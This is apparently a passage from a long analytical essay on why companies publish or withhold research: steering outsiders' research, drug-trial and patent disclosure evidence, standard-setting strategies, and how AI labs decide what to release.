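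Alexy and colleagues chose Arup, a success, to illustrate their theory. *Cui Bono?* contains no data on how often companies reveal something and nobody follows, though Alexy and colleagues list that as a risk, along with disclosing more than the company intended. They also ask whether a company could succeed too well, since outsiders who have become very similar to it may stop producing ideas it couldn't have had itself.

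### A choice between two topics

An example with invented numbers shows how a company can influence what researchers study without paying them. Suppose 100 university groups are each choosing a topic for their next project. Topic A is a problem the company faces, and topic B is unrelated to the company. A project on A brings a group $100,000 in grants and other rewards and costs $60,000, so its net value is $40,000. Topic B suits some groups better than others, and its net value is spread evenly across the groups from zero to $100,000. The 40 groups for which B is worth less than $40,000 choose A.

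The company then releases data and software tools that halve the cost of working on A.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a project on A | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a project on A | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Worth of a project on A | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Groups that choose A | 40 | 70 |
| Groups that choose B | 60 | 30 |

Thirty groups switch from B to A, although A is no more important than before. The 40 groups that would have chosen A anyway save $30,000 each. Another 30 stay with B because it is worth more than $70,000 to them. The company could have moved the same number of groups by adding $30,000 to A's expected reward, perhaps by offering jobs to people who publish on A. In either case, the public loses 30 projects on B, a loss the company has no reason to consider.

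Suppose each extra project on A is worth $50,000 to the company, and preparing the release costs $500,000. The 30 extra projects are worth $1.5 million, so the company gains $1 million. It would break even with 10 extra projects.

A rival can read the same results without paying anything. If it has better engineers, each extra project might be worth $80,000 to it, or $2.4 million in total. This need not matter to the company if the two sell in different markets, but if they compete, some of the rival's gain comes out of the company's profit. If each dollar the rival gains costs the company 25 cents, the company loses $600,000 but is still $400,000 better off than if it had released nothing. At 50 cents, it loses $1.2 million and would have done better to keep its data. The company breaks even at about 42 cents.

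The company can improve its position by withholding something the rival needs. If the results are worth only $20,000 per project without it, the rival gains $600,000. Even if the company loses 50 cents for every dollar the rival gains, it loses only $300,000 of its $1 million. Alexy and colleagues therefore expect more selective revealing from companies with modular knowledge, which can release one piece without exposing the others.

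In *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth used computer simulations to study when a company benefits from revealing its knowledge. Imitators were more likely to outperform the company when they were good at copying and at predicting how the copied knowledge would affect their own performance. Contributions from outside volunteers were key to any benefit for the company. In the topic example, those volunteers are the 30 groups that switch. If none of them had switched, the company would have spent $500,000 for nothing, and its rival might still have found a use for the data.

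### Steering and ordinary learning

Researchers also build on a company's published results because they are good, whatever the company wanted. The 30 groups in the example made a sensible choice, and they would have made the same one if a university had released the data. A rise in follow-on work after a publication is therefore poor evidence that the company was steering anyone.

A company steers others' research when it chooses what to disclose in order to influence what they study. Suppose it runs ten experiments and publishes only the three that favour its own approach. All three may be accurate, but readers might have picked another topic if they had seen all ten. Alexy and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company might bluff by publishing work it considers a dead end, hoping that others will waste money on it. They suggest this as a subject for future research and give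 no example.

A law that forces every company to disclose can help researchers measure how disclosure changes other people's work, because the companies didn't choose the timing. For the same reason, researchers can't use it to learn what a company would have hoped to achieve by disclosing voluntarily.

### How drug companies react to each other's trials

Drug development is a good place to look for these effects, because clinical trials leave a public record of what each company is working on. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual trials to study how companies responded when a competitor disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial. They invested less in that therapeutic area if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. Their response also depended on their own strength and on how relevant the disclosure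 was to their work.

Scientific learning alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. A new trial is a sign that someone thinks the area is promising, and a strong competitor's judgement should be at least as encouraging as a weak one's. The pattern makes more sense if companies also consider the competition they would face. Any competitor's progress suggests that the problem can be solved, but a strong competitor's progress reduces a company's own chance of success more than a weak one's does.

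Strong companies therefore have a reason to announce their trials, and weak companies have a reason to keep quiet. Zhang's results don't establish that companies act on these incentives. A strong company may announce a trial to recruit patients or reassure investors, and unintentionally drive rivals away.

Learning mattered more after a change in American law. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required drug companies to publish detailed results of clinical trials. Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh (2025) found that companies then suspended significantly more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones. According to NEOMA, a business school where one of the four researchers works, the study covered more than 1,000 companies and 6,500 trials between 2002 and 2012. It used difference-in-differences to compare projects that had more public information around them before the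 Act with projects that had less.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to companies learning from each other's failures. A company that sees a similar drug fail can stop developing its own before spending more. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals would usually prefer to hide its own failures and let them continue. The Act moved research away from some projects, mostly by releasing information that a strategic company would have kept secret.

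It is often unclear why a company abandons a particular trial. According to HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, a company may stop after its peers disclose related trials because the market looks crowded, because the peers' poor results have undermined its confidence in the whole area, or both. A company trying to push rivals away would hope they see a crowded market, but poor results are a reason to stop even if no competitor remains.

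Companies also kept some choice about what to disclose. HEC Paris notes that nobody was fined in the first seven years of the rule, which made compliance close to voluntary. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) reports that a company became 13% less likely to report its trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. This is some of the better evidence that competition affects what companies release, but it is weaker evidence of steering, because the company may be worried about how doctors will compare the two drugs rather than what its competitors will study next.

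### What earlier patent publication changed

Patents offer a broader test. The American Inventors Protection Act made most US patent applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 public 18 months after filing. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) examined whether inventors repeated less of each other's work when they could read about it sooner.

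They counted how often examiners cited a given patent to reject a later claim as obvious or not new. Their main comparison used 17,382 patents that inventors filed only in the United States, within a month before or after the Act took effect. Patents filed so close together should be much alike apart from how soon they became public. Those filed under the new rule blocked 9.9% to 13.3% fewer later claims in the United States and 5.4% to 10.2% fewer in Europe. Across the study's three methods, the estimated reductions ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%.

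The lower estimates are probably safer. Lück and colleagues counted only citations to granted patents, but under the new rule an examiner could cite the published application instead, which would lower the count even if inventors had changed nothing. Another method compares patents filed only in the United States with those also filed abroad. Examiners could switch to citing the published application for both groups, so the problem should largely cancel out. This method gives a fall of 2.9% to 4.5%, but it may understate the effect because the Act seems to have affected the comparison group too.

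Two further checks support the result. In Europe, blocking citations fell as a share of all citations, which a general change in citing habits would not explain. The Act let inventors keep an application secret if they sought no foreign patent, and about 15% of those eligible did so. Lück and colleagues found no significant fall in blocked claims for these secret applications compared with similar patents from before the Act.

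Fewer rejected claims may not mean less duplicated research. A company could run the same experiments as before, then read the earlier application and leave out of its own any claim that would be rejected. This would save time in the patent system but not in the laboratory. Lück and colleagues found no fall in R&D spending, and could not observe whether companies had moved the money to other topics.

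*Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (2018) comes closer to measuring the direction of research. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied the same Act, which they say brought publication forward by about two years. Afterwards, similar patents overlapped less, while distant but related patents overlapped more. Apparently, inventors working on nearly the same thing moved away from what they read, and inventors in neighbouring fields borrowed from it. The battery maker in the opening example would want both effects.

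However, Congress produced them by changing when everyone's applications became public. The studies show that publication can redirect research, but not how well a company could do so by choosing what to publish. At least one company, Nintendo, seems to have preferred delay. It filed 33 applications in the months around the Act's effective date, 29 of them on the last day before the Act took effect.

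### An experiment with early disclosure

Laws change many things at once, but an experiment can isolate the effect of seeing other people's work. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. Contestants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing programs to annotate gene sequences quickly and accurately. An automatic test scored every submission.

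Boudreau and Lakhani divided 733 people at random into three groups of similar skill. In one group, everyone could read each submission as soon as its author entered it. In another, nobody could read anyone else's code until the contest ended. The third group worked in secret for a week and then in the open.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for one week, then open | Open from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
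| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the secret group and produced the best solution. Thirty of its 33 active members read other people's code, opening an average of about 34 solutions each. Early and high-scoring solutions attracted the most readers.

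The open group also did less work. Its active members reported about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the secret group, and it made fewer than a third as many submissions. People who submit less usually try fewer approaches. Per 100 submissions, the open group tried more approaches than the secret group, 19 compared with about 8, so the total count of approaches is weak evidence that people were copying one another.

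The clustering of submissions is more convincing. A standard index of concentration was 52% higher in the open group, and all its submissions used approaches with above-median potential, judged by the best score anyone in the experiment achieved with each approach. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably explains some of the narrowing. They also had only one group under each rule, so a single influential early solution could have shaped the open group's result. The mixed group fell between the other two on every measure in the table, which makes a chance result less likely.

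Contestants in the open group had some reason to want others to copy their code, because half of the group's prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. But everyone could see the scores, so contestants could attract copiers only with code that was worth copying. They converged mostly through ordinary learning, which worked well.

Most research has no automatic test. A scientist who adopts a company's approach may need years to find out whether another would have been better, and by then may have data, tools and training only for the company's approach. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that early disclosure can lock people into a poor approach when the best one is unknown. A company that publishes early, with ready-to-use tools, could attract outsiders to an approach whose main advantage is that it came first.

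## How can giving research away make a technology the standard?

A technical standard is a specification that many firms follow so that their products work together. *Standards Setting and Antitrust* (2003) gives the example of tyre sizes, which let drivers fit tyres from any manufacturer to the same wheel. Video formats and the protocols that connect AI models to other software are also standards. Companies agree on some standards through a standards body, and others emerge because most buyers choose the same design.

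Standards matter most in markets with network effects, such as video recorders. The more people owned VHS recorders, the more films came out on VHS, and the more reason the next buyer had to choose VHS. Spencer (2003) notes in *Firms' Knowledge-Sharing Strategies in the Global Innovation System* that VHS may have beaten its rival Betamax because several firms licensed and produced it.

### A small share of a large market

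Suppose a company designs a new computer (the figures are invented). If it keeps the design to itself, software firms write little software for the machine, and the company sells 100,000 a year. If it publishes the design, other manufacturers build compatible machines, more software appears, and customers buy a million machines a year in total. The company sells only a fifth of these, or 200,000, and makes less profit on each.

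| | Closed design | Open design | Open design, cheaper rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible machines sold by all firms | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Company's share | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Profit per machine | $900 | $600 | $300 |
| Company's profit | $90 million | $120 million | $30 million |

Openness pays if:

open market × company's share × open profit per machine > closed market × closed profit per machine

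In the second column, the company's share falls to a fifth of what it was and its profit per machine falls by a third. For the company to gain, the market must grow to more than 7.5 times its original size (5 × 1.5), and it grows tenfold. In the third column, the market grows just as much, but rivals with lower costs take most of the benefit.

This condition is hard to meet without network effects. A kitchen knife is no more useful when other households own the same one, so a knife maker that published its designs would mostly gain competitors.

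A company may also publish because its closed design might lose to a rival's. Suppose two incompatible designs are competing and only one will last. The company would earn $300 million if its closed design won, but it has only a 20% chance of winning, so its expected earnings are $60 million. Publishing would raise the chance to 60% and cut the earnings from a win to $120 million, for expected earnings of $72 million. The company gains because publishing triples its chance of winning but divides the earnings by only 2.5. If it already had a 50% chance, publishing could at most double that, which wouldn't make up for the same cut in earnings, so it would do better to keep its design closed.

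### From publication to standard

Publication makes a technology cheaper to adopt. Spencer argues that published results give outsiders clues for overcoming technical obstacles and save them from costly experiments. Rotolo and colleagues add that wider adoption can lower production costs.

A manufacturer will also worry that once it has built a factory around the technology, the owner could demand higher licence fees or change the design to suit its own products. A published specification offers some protection, because the owner can't take it back. But publishing a design doesn't give anyone permission to use the patents on it, so adopters also want a promise about licences. Companies that contribute patented technology to a formal standard often have to license it to everyone at a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" rate, or for free, according to *Pawn to Save a Chariot, or Drawbridge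 Into the Fort?* (Toh and Miller, 2017).

Makers of complementary products need similar reassurance. A new kind of display needs its own production tools and materials, and suppliers have little reason to develop them for a design that only one firm uses. Spencer argues that each firm that joins adds money and effort to the design, and that well-respected firms attract others.

Publication also keeps others from patenting the basic technology and charging everyone who uses it. Parchomovsky points out that the publisher may still be able to patent improvements on the published work. Rivals can patent improvements too, so a company that wants the standard to stay free may have to keep publishing as the technology develops.

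### Sharing research on flat-panel displays

Spencer studied whether sharing research benefited makers of flat-panel displays between 1969 and 1989. About 115 firms were in the industry at some point during those years, and 80 of them published at least one paper. At the end of the period, the liquid crystal display (LCD) became the usual screen for laptops.

Spencer argues that a firm can influence the standard by publishing research that influences the criteria people use to choose one. This argument doesn't depend on network effects. Display designers, for example, have to trade resolution against weight, viewing angle and power consumption. A firm that publishes research on resolution may persuade others that resolution matters most, and they will then judge its high-resolution design more favourably.

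To measure success, Spencer estimated the value of each firm's German patents from how long the firm kept paying the annual fees to maintain them. The analysis used 3,448 company papers and adjusted for each firm's American patents and number of display researchers. Firms whose papers other organisations cited more often had more valuable patents. The number of papers a firm published was more weakly linked to patent value, and that link fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

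Publishing abroad and citations from abroad were significantly associated with patent value, but publishing in the firm's home country was not. The association was small. An increase of one standard deviation in foreign citations went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in patent value.

Spencer sees the difference between home and abroad as evidence against a recruitment explanation, because firms hire mostly at home. But a firm that planned to sell abroad had reason both to publish in foreign journals and to keep its German patents. Spencer adjusted for firm size but not separately for how international each firm was. Spencer acknowledges that the study doesn't show that sharing research caused the higher patent values.

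In all three five-year periods that Spencer compared, LCD firms also cited one another more than firms working on the two main competing technologies did. The gap was sometimes small. Between 1977 and 1981, LCD firms averaged 0.57 citation links per possible pair, compared with 0.50 for plasma display firms. More firms worked on LCDs in every period, so LCDs may have won because they were popular early rather than because their supporters shared more.

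This study defines success as holding valuable patents, so its results support publishing some research while protecting the rest, but provide little evidence about giving everything away.

### What the company must keep scarce

A company that gives away everything its rivals need has no advantage over them once its design becomes the standard, so it needs to keep something that becomes more valuable as the standard spreads. Suppose the computer maker also makes a $100 profit on each sale of a chip that every compatible machine needs and nobody else can make. With a closed design, it earns $90 million from machines and $10 million from chips. With an open design and cheaper rivals, it earns $30 million from machines and $100 million from chips. Opening the design now earns it $30 million more in total, even though rivals sell 90% of the machines.

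*How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) describes how Apple, IBM and Sun Microsystems each combined open-source and proprietary strategies. Sun had already been unusually open in its main business, workstations, which are powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists. *Changing competitive dynamics in network industries* (Garud and Kumaraswamy, 1993) examines why Sun gave rivals easy access to its technical knowledge and encouraged them to enter its market. In 1984, for example, Sun began broadly licensing its Network File System, which let different types of computer share data, according to the company history *Sun Microsystems, Inc*.

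Sun could still keep a head start on its competitors. Spencer cites Garud and Kumaraswamy for the idea that a firm can stay ahead through a series of temporary monopolies, selling each new product first, learning from making it, and moving on as competitors catch up. By the early 1990s Sun was the leading seller of workstations, and the large supply of software for its machines helped it keep customers even when competitors had faster processors. Sun was also quick to bring out cheap workstations, so openness may not fully explain its success.

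Other companies open one technology and keep a related one to themselves. Qualcomm licensed the signal-processing technology that base stations used in CDMA, a type of mobile network. It also designed its phone chips to work especially well with that technology, and came to dominate the CDMA phone chip market. Miller (2017) uses the case in *Value Creation, Appropriation, And Product Design Strategies In Technology Ecosystems* to show why a company's return from a standard may come mainly from technology outside the standard.

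Keeping a related technology can also make a company more cautious about offering its patented technology for use in a standard. Toh and Miller studied this choice among American makers of communications equipment between 1991 and 2008. Companies with more complementary technologies of their own were more inclined to offer patented technology to a standards body when few rivals worked in those complementary areas, and less inclined when the body had members that were good at taking over other firms' technology. A rival that learns how the offered technology works may be able to work out the part that the company kept.

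In a chapter of Miller's dissertation, Miller and Toh then measured how investors reacted to disclosures at 13 standards bodies between 1988 and 2010. Companies gained from disclosure only when they owned complementary technologies that they had not disclosed. A one-standard-deviation increase in those technologies raised a company's market value by 0.48% over three days, or about $328 million. These figures imply an average market value of about $68 billion, so the result may not apply to small firms.

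The undisclosed patents also seemed to become more valuable. Later patents cited them 13.3% more often after the company disclosed a complementary patent, compared with similar patents the same company owned. In another chapter, Miller finds that companies sued more often over these complementary patents once the standard was in place. *Complementary components and returns from coordination within ecosystems via standard setting* (Miller and Toh, 2022), the published version of the joint study, reports that returns were especially high when the undisclosed components were specific to the company.

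Hussinger and Schwiebacher (2015) found a more general benefit. Investors responded well when companies named the specific patents they were contributing, but not when companies made blanket statements that they held relevant patents. This may be compatible with Miller and Toh's finding, because more than two thirds of the disclosing companies in their sample owned several complementary technologies, and a positive average could come mostly from those companies.

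These studies are only indirect evidence about research papers. A granted patent is already public, so investors may be reacting to the news that a standard will use the technology rather than to the release of new knowledge.

### When rivals take the profit

The IBM personal computer, launched in 1981, became the standard, but much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft, which controlled its scarce parts. IBM published the machine's technical details, bought its processor from Intel and licensed its operating system from Microsoft. IBM kept the rights to the built-in program that started the machine, but competitors such as Compaq soon wrote legal substitutes. Buyers could then get a compatible computer from many manufacturers, most of which still needed Intel's processors and Microsoft's software.

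Flat-panel displays followed a somewhat similar path. Hart's *Flat Panel Displays* describes how the technology began in the United States in the 1960s, but manufacturing moved to Japan and then to Korea and Taiwan. Some American companies, including the glass maker Corning, remained central to the industry even with almost all manufacturing in East Asia. Manufacturing can move for many reasons besides published research, but a company that supplies what every manufacturer needs is less vulnerable when it does.

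A company can try to prevent such losses by keeping control of the standard, but this may drive adopters away. Sun faced this problem with Java, which it released in 1995 as a software technology for running programs across networks of different devices. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Sponsorship of Common Technological Standards* (Garud, Jain and Kumaraswamy, 2002) reports that Sun let developers download Java free and had licensed it to 38 companies by the end of 1995. Java had more than 200 licensees by the end of 1998.

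Some companies that Sun needed to adopt Java became opponents. Microsoft took a Java licence in 1995, and two years later Sun sued it for breaching the agreement. Hewlett-Packard announced its own version of Java for embedded devices in 1998, and the next year it and Microsoft joined a group that wanted to establish an alternative standard. Sun applied to two standards bodies to make Java an official standard, but abandoned the effort in December 1999 and began charging companies to use the Java brand.

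Java still became a common standard. Garud and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to the need for competitors to cooperate on a standard. If the sponsor gives up control, competitors may create incompatible versions, which weakens the network effect. If the sponsor keeps control, competitors have reason to fear that the standard will mainly benefit the sponsor.

### Promoting a standard while hiding a patent

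A company that hides its patent on a standard until after adoption can charge manufacturers more than one that discloses it beforehand. Suppose a standards body is choosing between two designs, and the second would cost manufacturers $1 more per product. If a company disclosed a patent on the first design, it could charge at most $1 per product, because manufacturers would otherwise choose the second. Once manufacturers have built their factories around the first design, switching might cost them $20 per product, so a company that revealed its patent only then could charge up to $20.

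According to Miller, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the computer maker Dell knowingly failed to tell the Video Electronics Standards Association about a patent that was central to a standard the group was setting. Dell demanded royalties only after the group had set the standard. As a result of the 1996 case, Dell had to license the patent free of charge and accept ten years of FTC oversight of its standard-setting activities.

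The FTC ruled against Rambus, a designer of memory chips, in a similar case, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 because the agency had not shown that Rambus's conduct harmed competition. So a company can profit from hiding a patent without necessarily breaking antitrust law.

The model in *Patent Disclosure in Standard Setting* helps explain why standards bodies have disclosure rules. A patent holder prefers to disclose its patent only after the standard is finished if it can then use its full bargaining power. It may disclose earlier if it can't rely on the other participants to keep contributing.

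A company that publishes a paper outside any standards body may face no such rule. It could publish a design while its patent application was still secret, encourage others to build on it, and let them discover the patent after they had invested.

Disclosure rules also don't cover complementary technologies that the standard doesn't require. Miller and Toh suggest that a company could use these technologies to lock customers in, though they offer no evidence that this has harmed anyone. Miller notes that China fined Qualcomm $975 million in 2015, in an antitrust case over accusations that the company had combined technologies required by a standard with complementary ones to restrict competition.

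## Which of these motives fit what AI companies publish and withhold?

AI companies publish research papers, software protocols, trained models and safety policies, but they keep most details of how they build their best models secret. Some have explained why, which documents a motive but doesn't rule out others. Where a company has given no reason, its motive can only be inferred from what it did.

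### Patents and trade secrets

A company has reason to block patents only if rivals might otherwise patent something it wants to use. Patenting in AI is growing. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts 37,808 published inventions in generative AI in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024.

The newer AI labs have applied for very few of these patents. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), Samsung applied for 682 American AI patents in 2025, Google for 671 and Microsoft for 585. OpenAI applied for 27, Anthropic for seven, and DeepSeek and xAI for none. These numbers are uncertain. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed 35 applications worldwide in 2025 alone, while WIPO counts only 35 in total up to late 2025. Both counts may miss recent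 applications that are still secret.

WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and moving quickly. Google has said openly that it uses secrecy. Laura Sheridan, its head of patent policy, told the US Senate in *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record* (2023) that trade secrets were a viable way to protect AI code. Outsiders could use Google's models only through an interface that Google monitored, so they saw only the models' answers, whereas a chemist can analyse a rival's drug itself.

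Google also patents heavily. Sheridan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan*, said that Google held more than 62,000 patents worldwide and sought patents on many AI innovations.

If most rivals keep their methods secret, a lab has fewer patents to block. Another company could still independently invent and patent something the lab already uses. American law reduces that risk by giving a company a defence if it had used the invention commercially for at least a year before the patent holder applied.

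### What Google did with the transformer

The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is probably the most valuable method that any AI company has published. Google researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, about three weeks after Google filed a provisional patent application. One of the resulting patents, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), lists the paper's eight authors as inventors.

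Google applied for a patent before publishing the paper, as a company would if it wanted the patent for itself. If it had only wanted to block other people's patents, it could have published the paper without paying to file. The paper still counted as prior art against later applications.

Google has kept adding to these patents. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that chooses each new piece of text using all the text before it, as most current chatbots do. Patent Leaderboard's *Ben Goodrich*, a page on one of the inventors, lists three more Google patents with the same title from 2025. Their legal reach depends on the wording of their claims, which may be much narrower than the title suggests.

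Google doesn't seem to have earned licence fees from any of this. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, called the transformer paper a cautionary tale because nobody pays Google for the technology (*China Science Daily*, 2026), though he might not know about private agreements between companies.

Google may be holding the patents mainly as protection against lawsuits. In *Patent Programs*, Google promises not to enforce certain patents against developers and users of open-source software unless they attack first. According to Google's *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation*, it also helped found the LOT Network, whose members are safe from lawsuits over patents that other members have sold to companies that buy patents in order to sue. These programmes show that Google generally wants to avoid lawsuits, but not what it intends to do with the transformer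 patents.

OpenAI made a similar promise in October 2024, when it pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge, in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), doesn't protect anyone who sues the company or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". Before the pledge, IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that the company had obtained nine American patents, some within nine or ten months of filing. OpenAI had given up part of the patent term to get some of them quickly, and IPKat speculated that it wanted to enforce them or use them in negotiations.

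*OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), by the law firm MBHB, argues that the exceptions are so broad that the pledge promises little. For example, a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought the company might be preparing to be sued. Courts have little experience with such promises. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, an academic article, notes that an English court was the first to interpret one, in a dispute between Moderna and the makers of a rival vaccine.

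If a rival sues a company over one invention, the company can countersue using a patent it holds on another, which a publication wouldn't allow it to do. A lab that worries about lawsuits may therefore prefer a few patents to many defensive papers.

### Do AI labs publish defensively?

Google, like several other large technology companies, has used defensive publication by posting short technical descriptions on Technical Disclosure Commons. The LOT Network describes this site as a free platform for defensive publications, which patent examiners can find through ordinary search tools. Google's posts cover many of its products, not only AI, so they are weak evidence about why Google DeepMind publishes research papers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a programme like IBM's bulletin.

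The timing of Google DeepMind's papers is also evidence against blocking rivals' patents as their main purpose. In 2025 its researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A paper held back this way couldn't block a patent that a rival filed for during those six months. An embargo makes more sense for a company that wants a head start or time to file its own patents.

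### How publication rules tightened

AI companies were unusually open in the 2010s. Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel showed in *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020) that companies were taking a growing part in AI research while companies in many other industries were retreating from science. They proposed that data helped explain this, because a company with exclusive data can publish a method and still do better with it than rivals who have only the paper.

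Companies also published to recruit researchers. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how large technology companies lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. These researchers also helped the companies understand university work, so absorptive capacity could also explain publishing in this period, but the promise is more direct evidence for recruitment as a motive.

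The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made secrecy more valuable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 four months later, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. The company cited both competition and safety as reasons in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, but did not indicate how much each mattered.

Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its own rules later. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one said, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). All of these details come from the Financial Times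 investigation, so repetition by other outlets adds no evidence.

More recent studies suggest that secrecy is common across the industry. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies withhold key information. John Ioannidis and colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than $1 billion. According to *China Science Daily*, over half had never had an employee as first or corresponding author of a paper or preprint. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

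The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their work, so it shows only that they take little part in academic publishing. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas suggested that drug companies have more reason to publish because patents protect what they disclose, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance.

Google has since changed what some of its best-known researchers work on. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that most of the researchers who originally wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, had moved to other jobs within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. This may reduce how much open science Google DeepMind produces, even if its publication rules stay the same.

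### Why publish safety research and withhold the rest?

Capability research makes AI models better at their tasks. If labs withhold it but publish safety research, an explanation has to account for both decisions. The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms in the earlier models.

| Explanation | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of spillovers | Withhold what would help rivals win customers | Publish if rivals gain little |
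| Blocking | Publish before rivals file for patents | Publish only where rivals might patent safety methods |
| Absorptive capacity | Publish enough to stay in contact with outside experts | Publish for the same reason |
| Recruitment | Publish unless secrecy is worth the higher wages | Publish |
| Reputation | Publish impressive results but not necessarily the methods | Publish work that makes the lab look careful |
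| Steering | Publish problems that outsiders could help solve | Publish problems, data and tools |
| Standard-setting | Publish interfaces that others can build on | Publish tests and policies that others can adopt |
| Preventing misuse | Withhold what would help attackers | Publish defences but withhold details of attacks |

The simplest explanation for the difference is that spillovers from safety research hurt the lab less. A better training method could help a rival take the lab's customers. A better safety test is less likely to, and the lab might even benefit if a rival uses it, because one company's accident could bring stricter rules for all of them. This explanation doesn't require the lab to be trying to influence anyone.

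But safety research can be commercially valuable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from AI safety researchers and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version together in 2017, when the commercial cost of sharing it may have been hard to foresee.

Recruitment can also explain the difference if stopping some researchers from publishing costs a lab more than it gains. Researchers who trained at highly ranked institutions want more pay in return for giving up publication than other researchers do, according to a study that Rotolo and colleagues cite. Suppose a lab has 300 capability researchers and 200 safety researchers, and each wants an extra $100,000 a year to give up publishing. Stopping everyone from publishing would cost $50 million a year, while stopping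 only the capability researchers would cost $30 million. The lab would make more money by letting the safety researchers publish unless their papers reduced its profit by more than $20 million a year.

Blocking rivals' patents fits the pattern worst. A lab that published mainly for this reason would focus on valuable capability methods, which labs seem most eager to keep secret.

The evidence that companies withhold research to protect their reputations is mixed. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said that Google DeepMind had held back work showing that its own models performed worse. A company protecting its reputation would do that. But DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which might have made Google look better by comparison. It may have wanted to avoid a situation where the two companies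 published such papers about each other.

Labs also publish on some kinds of safety more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 15% to 18% of the company papers, depending on how one reads the study's totals, and 12% to 13% of the university papers. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release.

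Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in models already in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical errors. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have financial and reputational reasons to avoid documenting harm from their own products. That is plausible, but the share for university papers was only 6%, so company motives can't explain most of the neglect. Universities lack the data on real users that such research often needs.

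The companies' wish for secrecy can extend to safety work by outsiders. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A lab's wish to restrict findings may therefore depend more on whether they reveal its methods than on whether they concern safety or capabilities.

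### Two releases from late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

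The reputation motive fits this release well. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and the Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check them. OpenAI could show how strong its model was without explaining how it had built the model. Angenendt and Ganglmair described the same tactic in companies that announce a secret patent application.

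Such a display might impress customers, investors and recruits, or discourage rivals. It could also steer mathematicians away from a problem the model had solved, or toward the consequences of the solution. These are all inferences, and we can't tell from the release alone which audience OpenAI had in mind.

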